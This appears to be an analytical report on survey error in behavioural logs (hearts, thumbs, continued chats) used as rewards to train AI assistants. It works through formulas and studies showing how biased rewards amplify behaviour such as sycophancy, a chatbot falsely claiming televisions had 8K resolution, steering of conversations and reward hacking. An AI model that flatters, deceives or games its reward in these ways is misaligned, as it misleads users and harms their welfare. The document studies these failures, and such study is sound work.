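# Survey error in behavioural logs used to train AI assistants

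## Behavioural logs as reward, and how survey researchers classify error

A behavioural log records what people did with a product. Companies that run AI assistants keep these logs to bill customers, trace faults and count visits, and some now also train their assistants on them. Because nobody wrote down whether the assistant's reply was good, these companies have to infer it from actions such as a click or a kept edit. Survey researchers have worked on a similar problem for some eighty years. They also draw conclusions about things they cannot observe from records that are incomplete and partly wrong, and they have terms for the ways this can go wrong. Such failures can affect millions of people. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and whose training had included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

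### Three kinds of record

Explicit feedback is a deliberate reaction to a reply, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model on the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave by pressing and holding a message. They call the heart an implicit signal, but it is explicit by this definition because users mean it as a reaction.

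Engagement signals are traces of use that the user did not mean as a judgement, like sending another message or coming back the next day. In *CharacterFlywheel*, another Meta team (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether users of the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. The team took this as a sign that the content was engaging and satisfactory.

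An operational record, such as a merged code change, a kept edit or a closed support case, shows that a piece of work got done. Composer is an AI agent in the code editor made by the company Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues compare versions of the agent partly by how often its edits persist in the customer's code.

### From a click to a changed model

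Developers usually train on human judgements with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) divides into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example replies. Next, human raters compare replies to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which predicts a score for any reply. Finally, developers train the language model to write replies that score higher, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Behavioural logs are used in the second stage, where users' actions supplement or replace the raters' choices.

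One example is the heart reaction on Meta AI, which a user gives by pressing a message and picking the heart. Han and colleagues recorded each reply as a row of data containing up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the reply and a label, 1 for a heart and 0 for none. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the team oversampled those messages until they made up 10% of a million rows in total. On these rows it trained a reward model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that outputs the estimated probability of a heart. A larger assistant then wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the candidate with the best score. The team used this reward model alongside two others, for helpfulness and safety, which were trained on expert annotations. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received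 28% more of them than the version trained with none.

For a given prompt, a standard way of writing what the last step maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a reply, $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the assistant under training (treated as a probability distribution over replies) and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

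The penalty is needed because a reward model has learned from a limited range of replies, and its scores for very different ones are guesses. Nie and colleagues used such a penalty (theirs measures drift from a moving average of earlier versions) and still overshot once. Their reward model for user traffic scored the twelfth version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but use per active user was 2.9% lower in the live test. The penalty also ignores direction, so it penalises a step towards better replies as much as an equally large step towards replies that merely collect hearts.

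Some products skip the reward model. Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts with a keystroke, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

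$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so training favours suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. (The reward in actual use is more complicated, and also depends on the size of the suggestion.) Cursor needs one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect data for the next step. A mistake in how the editor records acceptances could therefore alter the product the same day.

### Scoring replies in pairs or one at a time

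A pairwise reward model learns from comparisons: someone saw two replies to the same prompt and chose one. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first reply wins:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

With equal scores, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding five points to both replies does not change the probability, and any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

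A pointwise reward model learns from single replies, each with its own label. Meta's heart model is of this type and predicts how often a reply will get a heart. In an invented example, replies to a thank-you message get a heart 1% of the time and replies to a tax question 0.05% of the time. A good pointwise model will then score almost any reply to a thank-you above almost any tax answer. This ranking correctly predicts hearts, but it doesn't help decide which of two tax answers is better.

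With most logs, a company has reason to train its reward model pointwise, on one reply at a time, because the user normally saw only one reply and nobody knows what the same user would have done with another. Any two replies being compared then come from different people in different conversations, so the reward model has to separate the effect of the reply from the effects of the person and the topic. Having one rater compare two replies to the same prompt avoids most of this problem.

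The terms are not quite settled. Nie and colleagues use "pointwise" for a model that scores one reply at a time but learned from pairs. They also trained yes-or-no models of user signals, but found the signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two of these models, for continued chats and thumbs-up reactions, to help select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences.

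### How an estimate goes wrong

*Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) gives the example of a survey to estimate what share of US adults has no health insurance. Researchers who hand out invitations in doctors' waiting rooms will find too few uninsured people, however well they word the question, and a badly worded question will give a wrong answer even with a perfect sample. Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, in the section "The total survey error framework", calls these two sources of error representation (whom you talk to) and measurement (what you learn from those conversations). The total survey error of an estimate includes the errors from both.

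A log is used to estimate the target value, which is the quality of a reply that the training signal is supposed to represent. The main types of survey error apply to logs as follows, and the examples are invented.

| Error | Definition | In the insurance survey | In a behavioural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Some intended people or uses cannot appear in the data, or cases that do not belong do appear | The list of telephone numbers omits adults without a phone and includes businesses | Customers whose contracts forbid training on their chats leave no record; automated scripts leave plenty |
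| Sampling | Researchers use only some of the available cases | Another random thousand adults would give a slightly different share | Another random subset of the chats would give slightly different scores |
| Nonresponse | Cases with an answer differ from cases without one | Insured adults agree to an interview more readily | Delighted users leave hearts; mildly disappointed users leave nothing |
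| Measurement | What researchers take the record to mean differs from the true value for that case | A respondent counts a pharmacy discount card as insurance | A user writes again because the reply failed, and the company counts a satisfied user |
| Processing | Filtering, matching, coding or resampling adds a mistake | A coder files "I'm on my wife's plan" under uninsured | A script attaches a thumbs-up to the wrong reply |
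| Adjustment | Weights meant to repair the other errors rest on the wrong characteristics | Weights for age and sex leave out income | Weights for country leave out the mood of the conversation |

Survey textbooks split the measurement row into validity, which concerns whether the question captures the concept, and response error, which concerns whether people answer the question truthfully. This split is mostly unnecessary for a log because nobody was asked a question, so "measurement error" can cover the whole difference between the recorded action and the target value.

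Nonresponse is harder to see in a log than in a survey. A survey file records a refusal as a blank, but the heart data records a missing heart as a 0, so a user who loved the reply but did not press the heart gets the same label as one who hated it. Engagement signals have little nonresponse, because everyone who gets a reply either continues the chat or does not. A company that switches from hearts to continued chats therefore removes most of its nonresponse error but probably adds measurement error.

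### Bias, variance and the size of the log

Salganik suggests imagining the same survey a thousand times over. The estimates will scatter, and the spread is the variance. Their average may also miss the truth, and the distance by which it misses is the bias. The two combine in a simple identity:

$$\text{mean squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Collecting more data reduces variance because random errors tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce bias, which pushes the estimate in the same direction each time. Suppose 60% of an assistant's replies are good, but 75% of the clicks are thumbs-up because happy users click more. The share of thumbs-up clicks then overestimates the share of good replies by about 15 percentage points, whether the log contains 1,000 independent clicks or a million. The larger log only reduces the standard error, from 1.4 percentage points to 0.04.

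The classic case is the *Literary Digest* poll, which predicted the wrong winner of the 1936 US presidential election. Keusch and Kreuter (2022), in *Digital Trace Data*, observe that the magazine sought a large sample and overlooked who had a telephone or a magazine subscription when it assembled its mailing lists. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, apply the point to AI systems that learn from observed human behaviour. They note that every type of survey error except random sampling error persists in full in big data sets, and conclude that developers should, where possible, align models to principles stated in advance. The statistical premise is sound, but the conclusion goes further than survey practice would, since survey researchers who know enough about a bias can often reduce it.

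Random error does fairly little damage. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each of a set of reply pairs. They trained one reward model only on the unanimous cases and another on all cases, using one annotator's verdict picked at random for each. On test pairs where the annotators agreed, the models were correct 70.9% and 71.0% of the time, respectively, against 66.8% without this training. The disagreements therefore behaved much like noise that training averages away. The experiment would not have detected a bias shared by all three annotators, such as a preference for cheerful replies, because the test labels would have had the same bias.

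### What changes when nobody designed the question

Work on the total survey error framework began in the 1940s. Robert Groves and co-authors gave it a standard textbook form in 2009, dividing error into measurement and representation, and Paul Biemer published an overview of it in 2010. The framework assumed that a researcher had written the questions and chosen whom to ask. Amaya, Biemer and Kinyon (2020), in *Total error in a big data world*, extended it to data that was not collected for research. They tried it out on the floor area of American homes, comparing answers from a national energy survey with figures in three commercial databases, Zillow, Acxiom and CoreLogic. Disputes about floor area can be settled by measuring the home, but there is no comparable way to settle disputes about the quality of a chatbot's reply.

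*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts the survey error framework to the traces that people leave on online platforms. Its main example is measuring the president's approval rating. A pollster asks people whether they approve of the way the president is handling the job. A researcher using tweets has to decide whether a friendly tweet counts as approval, though it may be about the president's family or a joke. The researcher therefore interprets the data without having asked a question that defines what it measures. The same is true of the heart on Meta AI. No one asked users "was this answer correct?", and the training team decides whether to treat hearts as a sign of satisfaction.

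Traces also have an advantage over interviews, according to Sen and colleagues, because people who do not know that a researcher is watching have no reason to give the answer that makes them look good. This advantage may be weaker for AI assistants, where users can see from the thumbs-up button that someone is collecting their opinions.

Sen and colleagues also add platform affordances error, a type of error that interviews lack in this form. It arises because the design and customs of a product shape what people do on it. A length limit changes how people write, and a site with only a like button records no dislikes. If leaving a heart takes a long press, most hearts will come from people who know the gesture. When the company redesigns the button, the rate of hearts may jump even though the replies have not improved.

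The unit of analysis is also less clear in a log than in a survey. Each questionnaire comes from one respondent, but a single user can produce thousands of log events, and several members of a family may share an account. Sen and colleagues warn against treating traces as if each came from a separate person. In training, heavy users have more influence on what counts as a good reply. Variance also shrinks more slowly than the number of rows suggests, because a thousand clicks from one person carry less information than a thousand clicks from a thousand people.

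Keusch and Kreuter argue that the quality of trace data depends on what one wants to learn from it, and the same holds when developers use the data to train an assistant. A record of continued chats may be an excellent measure of how much people use a product but a poor measure of whether its answers were true.

### Survey methods and training data so far

Eckman and colleagues made the most direct case for bringing survey methods to AI training. They argue that labelling data resembles filling in a web survey: people read an item, form a judgement and pick from fixed options, and they take the same shortcuts. In one experiment they report, people marked tweets as hateful or offensive. Annotators flagged more tweets when the two questions appeared on separate screens than when they appeared together, and models trained on the two-screen labels performed better. The researchers also worry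 about who does the labelling. Of the workers who labelled data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. If the traits that lead people to take up such work also affect the labels they give, those labels will bias the model.

Their definition of labels is broad and includes human feedback for reinforcement learning, but they mainly discuss paid labellers and crowdworkers. Later work has had a similar focus. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested survey weighting in a simulation with 3,000 tweets and two invented types of annotator, one more easily offended than the other. They under-represented the more easily offended type, then duplicated its labels until the mix matched the population. For offensive language, this brought the model's predicted probabilities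 back in line with those from a balanced pool, though the imbalance had barely affected its yes-or-no accuracy. For hate speech, which is rarer, duplicating labels did not clearly work on the full set of tweets. Both results are relevant to hearts and thumbs, which are even rarer than hate speech.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, start from the old survey finding that people will answer questions even when they have no opinion. When they removed the annotators who contradicted themselves most from existing annotation data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

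A paid labeller gets an assigned item, written instructions and a reason to finish. A user gets none of these, and may or may not react while doing something else. Several remedies that Eckman and colleagues propose therefore have no direct equivalent for an existing log, because no one can go back and shuffle the order of the items, pretest the wording or add test questions with known answers. Weighting can still be used if, as they require, the data include the traits that influence both whether people respond and how they respond. Companies may know a user's country and subscription, but they are less likely to know whether the user was in a good mood or could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

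Training logs also differ from surveys in their end product, which is a model that chooses between replies. An error in a log therefore matters mainly when it changes which reply ranks higher, whereas any bias in the number a survey produces is a fault.

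## Define the target and find which errors change the trained model

Before measuring any error, the auditor has to write down the target value, because error is the distance from that value and the log does not contain it. The auditor then has to work out which errors would change the assistant's behaviour, since many large errors would not and some small ones would.

### Four candidates for the target value

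| Target value | A reply is good if | How an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary approval | the user likes it on reading it | Ask the user at once |
| Task success | it gets the job done | Run the code, look up the facts |
| Satisfaction on later reflection | the user is still glad of it after seeing the consequences | Ask again days or weeks later |
| Welfare | the user's life goes better for it, whatever the user thinks of it | Give random groups different versions and follow how they fare |

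A thumbs-up records momentary approval fairly directly, but it can measure the other three badly. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot's help for products whose features they could not see, such as a television that had to have 8K resolution. People rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The researchers had trained one chatbot on verdicts from the end of the conversation and another on verdicts that followed a simulated outcome, with a larger language model playing the shopper and giving the verdicts in both cases. True utility is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable one, with higher values for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option.

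| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdicts | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Verdicts after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the two chatbots by immediate ratings would judge them equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. A log of those ratings would accurately record momentary approval but be close to useless for finding out whether people bought the right television.

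Users can also regret a task that the assistant completed successfully. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran automated classifiers over conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They found about 50 cases in which users sent partners, relatives or love interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and frequently regretted it immediately. The task had succeeded in that the users wanted a message and sent it. In about 50 other cases, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or similar distortions, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. A later survey would find these users satisfied, so only a welfare target would count the harm. User ratings of Claude showed a similar pattern. Conversations with signs that a user had adopted a false belief got an above-average share of thumbs-up, while those with signs that a user had acted against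 their own values got a much lower share.

Welfare is the hardest of the four to measure. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made warmer and colder versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B, which differed in how much they encouraged a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. People rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but only 0.2 points more helpful, which is indistinguishable from zero. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The warm versions' lead in engagingness fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, so a log dominated by new users would exaggerate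 how engaging people find warmth in the long run.

Survey researchers use the term specification error for a mismatch between the concept a study needs and the concept it records. In a log, this is the part of measurement error that would remain if every user clicked honestly and the software stored every click correctly. Rodemann and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's preferences in conversation with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey beforehand. Both sets of preferences are real, and a company has to specify which one it intends to measure.

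A usable definition of the target states who judges, what they judge and when. An invented example is "a tax specialist who has seen the user's documents finds no material mistake in the reply". If a user likes a reply that contains a wrong tax figure and clicks thumbs-up, that click is an error in the log under this definition, but it would be correct data if the target were "the user likes the reply".

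Statistics cannot settle which definition is right. Momentary approval may be a reasonable target for a chat character meant to entertain, but it is a poor one for tax advice. Nobody can observe welfare for a single reply, so an auditor will usually do better to judge single replies by task success or later reflection, and to measure welfare in a separate trial of the whole assistant.

### How an error reaches the assistant

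Write $v(x,y)$ for the target value of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward that the company derives from its log. The error $e$ is the difference:

$$r(x,y)=v(x,y)+e(x,y)$$

If training finds the best possible compromise between this reward and the penalty $\beta$ for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the result has a known form, which Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) give in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. With the reward split into its two parts, it becomes

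$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{v(x,y)/\beta}\;e^{e(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the last factor, the $e$ in the exponent is the error and the base is the constant 2.718. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one and depends only on the prompt. The factor with $v$ changes the probabilities as training on true values would, and the factor with the error distorts the result. With $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.1 in a reply's favour multiplies its weight by 2.7, and an error of 0.3 multiplies it by 20.

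Auditors are usually more interested in a type of behaviour, such as agreeing with the user, than in any single reply. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. When differences in reward are small compared with $\beta$, the exponential $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$. The change in the behaviour's frequency is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]\;\approx\;\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,v)}{\beta}+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,e)}{\beta}$$

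Both covariances run over the replies that the starting model might give to the same prompt. If the behaviour starts with frequency $p$, and the average error is $\bar e_1$ for replies that show it and $\bar e_0$ for replies that do not, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g,e)=p(1-p)(\bar e_1-\bar e_0)$$

An error's effect on a behaviour depends on the gap in average error between replies with the behaviour and replies without it. The overall size of the error does not appear in the formula. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that an error has little immediate effect on a behaviour that the starting model almost never shows.

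### Which errors cancel

If the log overrates every possible reply to a prompt by 0.4, each reply's weight and $Z(x)$ rise by the same factor, so the assistant behaves exactly as before. The extra hearts that thank-you messages attract are therefore harmless in themselves, as is a habit of clicking more generously on Fridays. Only errors that depend on the reply can change which reply is preferred, so for each error the auditor can ask whether it would have been different if the assistant had given another reply to the same prompt.

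Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated thumbs up or down. They found above-average approval where Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. This may not lead training to produce more such replies, because people who want a verdict on their ex-partner may rate any reply generously, and that generosity cancels out when different replies to them are compared. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how the same users would have rated other replies.

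They also compared replies to the same prompt. For each of 360 synthetic prompts, they sampled 32 replies and used one of Anthropic's preference models (reward models) to pick the best. This hardly changed the share of disempowering replies. Anthropic had trained that model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so a reward model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might do worse. Still, high approval across conversations does not show which of two replies the same user would prefer.

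Experiments that vary the reply give better evidence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic replies about a personal conflict, which told them what they wanted to hear, rated the quality 0.38 points higher and their likelihood of returning 0.51 points higher. Their willingness to repair the relationship was 0.53 points lower. If the target is the user's welfare, and repairing the relationship would serve it, a log of ratings or return visits contains error that depends on the reply and favours sycophancy.

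The cancellation holds for a fixed prompt but can fail in a conversation, where the prompt includes everything said so far, including the assistant's own replies. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some people to discuss personal matters and others to discuss government policy. In the first session, the personal conversations scored 3.9 points higher for likeability and 2.6 points higher for engagingness. An assistant rewarded for later ratings could raise them by steering a policy question towards the user's feelings, even though participants rated the personal conversations 4.3 points less helpful over the month.

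For example, suppose users rate every reply 0.1 higher once a conversation has become personal, and a certain opening question raises the chance of this from 20% to 50%. Asking that question increases the expected reward on the next turn by 0.03. With $\beta=0.1$, this multiplies the odds of asking it by 1.35, even though the error favours no reply over another when the prompt is fixed.

Another exception arises when the assistant can decline to reply. Cursor's Tab feature, for example, can stay silent instead of suggesting an edit. If the editor overcounts acceptances by 10 percentage points for every suggestion, the error cancels when two suggestions are compared, but not when a suggestion is compared with silence. Training would then favour showing suggestions with a true acceptance rate above 15% instead of the intended 25%.

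Finally, a reward model may turn a harmless difference between prompts into a harmful one between replies. If it has learned which topics attract hearts, it may give a higher score to a tax answer that ends with a warm sign-off common in conversations on those topics.

### Random flips and reply-dependent flips

A simple formula shows why random errors do so little damage. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, study labels on single replies, such as clicks and likes, in which a true verdict sometimes turns into its opposite. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a good reply gets a bad label and $\nu$ the probability that a bad reply gets a good one. If a share $p$ of replies is truly good, the share with a good label is

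$$q=(1-\mu-\nu)\,p+\nu$$

If one type of reply is good 70% of the time and another 60%, flipping 20% of all labels at random changes the shares labelled good to 0.62 and 0.56. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, but the better type still leads. Training on these labels with $\beta=0.06$ would give the same mix of the two types as training on perfect labels with $\beta=0.1$, provided the log is large enough to estimate the shares well. Random flips therefore act like a stronger drift penalty, which a company can offset by lowering $\beta$.

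The two flip rates need not be equal. If satisfied users hardly ever leave a heart and the log records a missing heart as 0, $\mu$ may exceed 99%. The replies to a prompt still keep their order as long as $\mu+\nu$ is below 1 and both rates are the same for every reply.

That last condition is the most easily broken. In another invented case, 40% of the weaker type's replies are bad, and users approve some of these because they cannot spot the mistake. They label every other reply correctly. Once they approve more than a quarter of the bad replies, the weaker type's score passes the stronger type's 0.70 and the order reverses, with only about 10% of the weaker type's labels wrong. In the earlier case, wrong labels on 20% of all replies left the ranking intact, so the overall error rate is a poor guide to whether errors will change the ranking.

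We have good reason to expect reply-dependent flips in a log. Liang and colleagues argue that people who rate advice immediately are partly predicting how it will turn out, and that the advice influences their prediction. In one of their examples, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A more convincing false claim produces a larger rating error in its favour.

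Xia and colleagues describe similar biases in AI models that judge replies. Some models favour longer answers, and some favour whichever answer comes first. Showing the answers in random order turns the bias towards the first answer into ordinary noise, but it doesn't remove the length bias, because changing an answer's position doesn't change its length.

Pan and colleagues note that flip rates vary from case to case, and that working them out generally requires some clean labels as well as the noisy ones.

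### Frank and agreeable replies

Suppose users of an advice assistant describe a flawed plan. Frank replies mention the flaw, and agreeable ones praise the plan. Using invented numbers, say that 70% of frank replies and 60% of agreeable ones are good by the chosen target value, since some plans work out despite the flaw. In the log, frank replies score 0.54 and agreeable ones 0.75, so the errors are −0.16 and +0.15. Unequal click rates alone could produce this distortion.

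If the starting model gives each type half the time, the trained assistant's share of agreeable replies is

$$\frac{e^{0.75/\beta}}{e^{0.75/\beta}+e^{0.54/\beta}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.21/\beta}}$$

With $\beta=0.1$ this comes to 89%. The true values would have given a share of $1/(1+e^{0.10/\beta})$, or 27%.

| $\beta$ | Agreeable replies after training on the log | Agreeable replies after training on true values |
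|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 12% |

A weaker penalty makes the assistant worse here because the reward is wrong. With a correct reward, it would make the assistant better. The first-order formula works well at the top of the table, where it predicts 55% and 60%. At $\beta=0.1$ it predicts an impossible 102.5%, though it still gives the right direction in this example. Calculating the magnitude under strong training requires the exponential.

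The result also depends on the starting share of agreeable replies. Training on the log multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by $e^{2.1}$, or about 8.2, so one round raises a 5% share to 30%. If the company uses the trained assistant as its new starting model and repeats the process with the same scores, the share rises to 78% and then to 97%. A drift penalty limits the change in each round, but it does not limit the total drift if the reference point moves with the assistant.

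Scoring errors can have an even larger effect when training selects the best of several candidates. Han and colleagues at Meta moved their assistant towards the best-scoring of four candidate replies. In this example, an agreeable reply wins whenever at least one of the four is agreeable, which happens 94% of the time if each reply is equally likely to be agreeable or frank. With the true values, it would win only if all four were agreeable, which happens 6% of the time. Selection uses only the ranking, so a log that scored agreeable replies 0.71 and frank ones 0.70 would have the same effect.

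### Formal results on amplified sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of this derivation. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In the notation used here (their $\beta$ is the inverse of this one), their exact result for any behaviour $g$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

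For the frank and agreeable replies, this gives a rise of 39 percentage points, from 50% to the same 89%. They also prove that the covariance with the reward itself determines the direction of change under weak optimisation. They do not split the reward into value and error, but covariance is additive, so the split follows at first order. In the exact formula, the two parts multiply, so they do not separate as neatly. Their theorems treat the earlier turns of a conversation as fixed and so do not cover an assistant that steers the user.

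Strong optimisation can reverse the direction of change, because rare replies with very high scores come to dominate the exponential. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which weak training increases a behaviour and strong training reduces it. The reverse is also possible. In an invented example, plain replies score 0.50 and flattering ones 0.45, except that one flattering reply in a hundred contains a phrase that raises its score to 1.0. Flattery scores lower on average, and with $\beta=1$ its share falls slightly, from 50% to 49%. With $\beta=0.1$ it rises to 68%. Replies with the high-scoring phrase go from 0.5% to 48% of all replies, an increase that an auditor comparing only average scores would miss.

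*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how bad such extremes can get, and it too treats the reward as true utility plus error. If the error is independent of utility and extreme errors are exponentially rare, weakening the penalty can still raise utility indefinitely, assuming utility has no upper limit. If extreme errors are more common than that, some assistants earn an arbitrarily high reward while barely drifting from the starting model and being no more useful. The scores of two public reward models mostly looked like the safer case, and a reward with an upper limit, such as a click probability, rules out the worse one. But the reassuring result requires the error to be independent of utility, and the researchers think this condition seems not to hold in practice. It fails in the frank and agreeable example, where the error depends on the feature that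 makes a reply less good.

The tilt towards agreement has to come from the data. Shapira and colleagues show that if raters' choices between pairs of replies fit the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on those choices scores agreeing replies higher on average than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing reply are positive. Agreeing replies can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. For example, if 90% of them win with probability 0.6 and the other 10% with probability 0.01 (invented figures), they win 54% of the time but have a lower average score than correcting replies.

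They then measured the tilt in public reward models, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30% to 40% the agreeing replies had the higher average score. When they picked the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets of candidates, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies scored higher on average and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. These results support the mechanism but don't estimate the tilt in behavioural logs.

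The researchers also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In the frank and agreeable example, the penalty would be 0.21, and the share of agreeable replies would stay at 50%. Lowering that share to the 27% implied by the true values would take a penalty of 0.31, which nobody can calculate from the log. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which the assistant might learn to fool.

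*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) changes the reward instead, using the Bayesian truth serum, a rule that scores an answer together with a prediction of what others will answer. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, honest replies earn a strictly higher expected reward than sycophantic ones when the group of replies is large enough. It does not prove that training will make the model reply honestly.

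Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters may favour replies that agree with a mistaken belief partly because they share it, and that this is most likely when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. They therefore expect such data to produce more sycophantic rewards than data from independent raters, though they have not tested this. The conjecture applies directly to logs of thumbs and hearts, where the person who wrote the prompt is nearly always the judge.

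## Check whose conversations are missing from the log

A user's opinion of a reply can affect training only if the conversation is in the training log. Contracts, privacy settings and filters keep many conversations out. To find out how much this matters, the auditor first writes down whom the company wants to serve and what those people will use the assistant for. The product plan is a better source for this than the log, which only describes the people who are in it. If the plan is for office workers to draft contracts with the assistant, but the log contains only conversations from personal accounts, the auditor can identify the largest gap without counting conversations.

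The auditor then lists every rule that keeps conversations out of the log and counts how many each one removes. In this invented month, the intended users had one million conversations.

| Rule | Removes, in this order | Would remove on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with businesses and schools | 220,000 | 220,000 |
| Training opt-outs | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Temporary and deleted chats | 50,000 | 110,000 |
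| Safety and privacy filters | 40,000 | 75,000 |
| Remaining in the log | 600,000 | |

The rules overlap, so the number of conversations each one removes depends on the order in which they run. The filters would catch 75,000 conversations, but earlier rules have removed 35,000 of them. Billing and account records can supply most of these counts without anyone reading a chat. People who have stopped using the product don't appear even in the million, so the auditor needs a separate count of closed and dormant accounts. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) argues that interaction logs reflect only active and frequent users and therefore miss what potential users would need.

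### What the companies' terms let in

At OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, whether conversations are used for training depends mainly on whether the account is personal or business. OpenAI's terms are in *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic has two pages titled *Is my data used for model training?*, one for consumer plans and one for commercial products. The other terms come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The terms below applied in late 2026.

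| Company | In the training data | Left out | Can feedback bring in a conversation that would be left out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Personal ChatGPT accounts (Free, Plus, Pro), unless the user opts out | By default, Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces and the API; temporary chats | Yes, the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code on those plans, if the user's setting allows it | By default, Claude for Work, Claude Gov and the API; incognito chats | Yes, the entire conversation, on commercial products too |
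| Google | Gemini Apps chats while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Chats while it is off; temporary chats. Work and school accounts may have other terms | Yes, along with context that includes the last 24 hours of chats |
| Meta | Interactions with Meta AI | Data of people in the EU who object; private messages that nobody shares with the AI | Not stated |
| GitHub (Copilot) | Free, Pro and Pro+ accounts since 24 April 2026, unless the user opts out | Business and Enterprise accounts | No |

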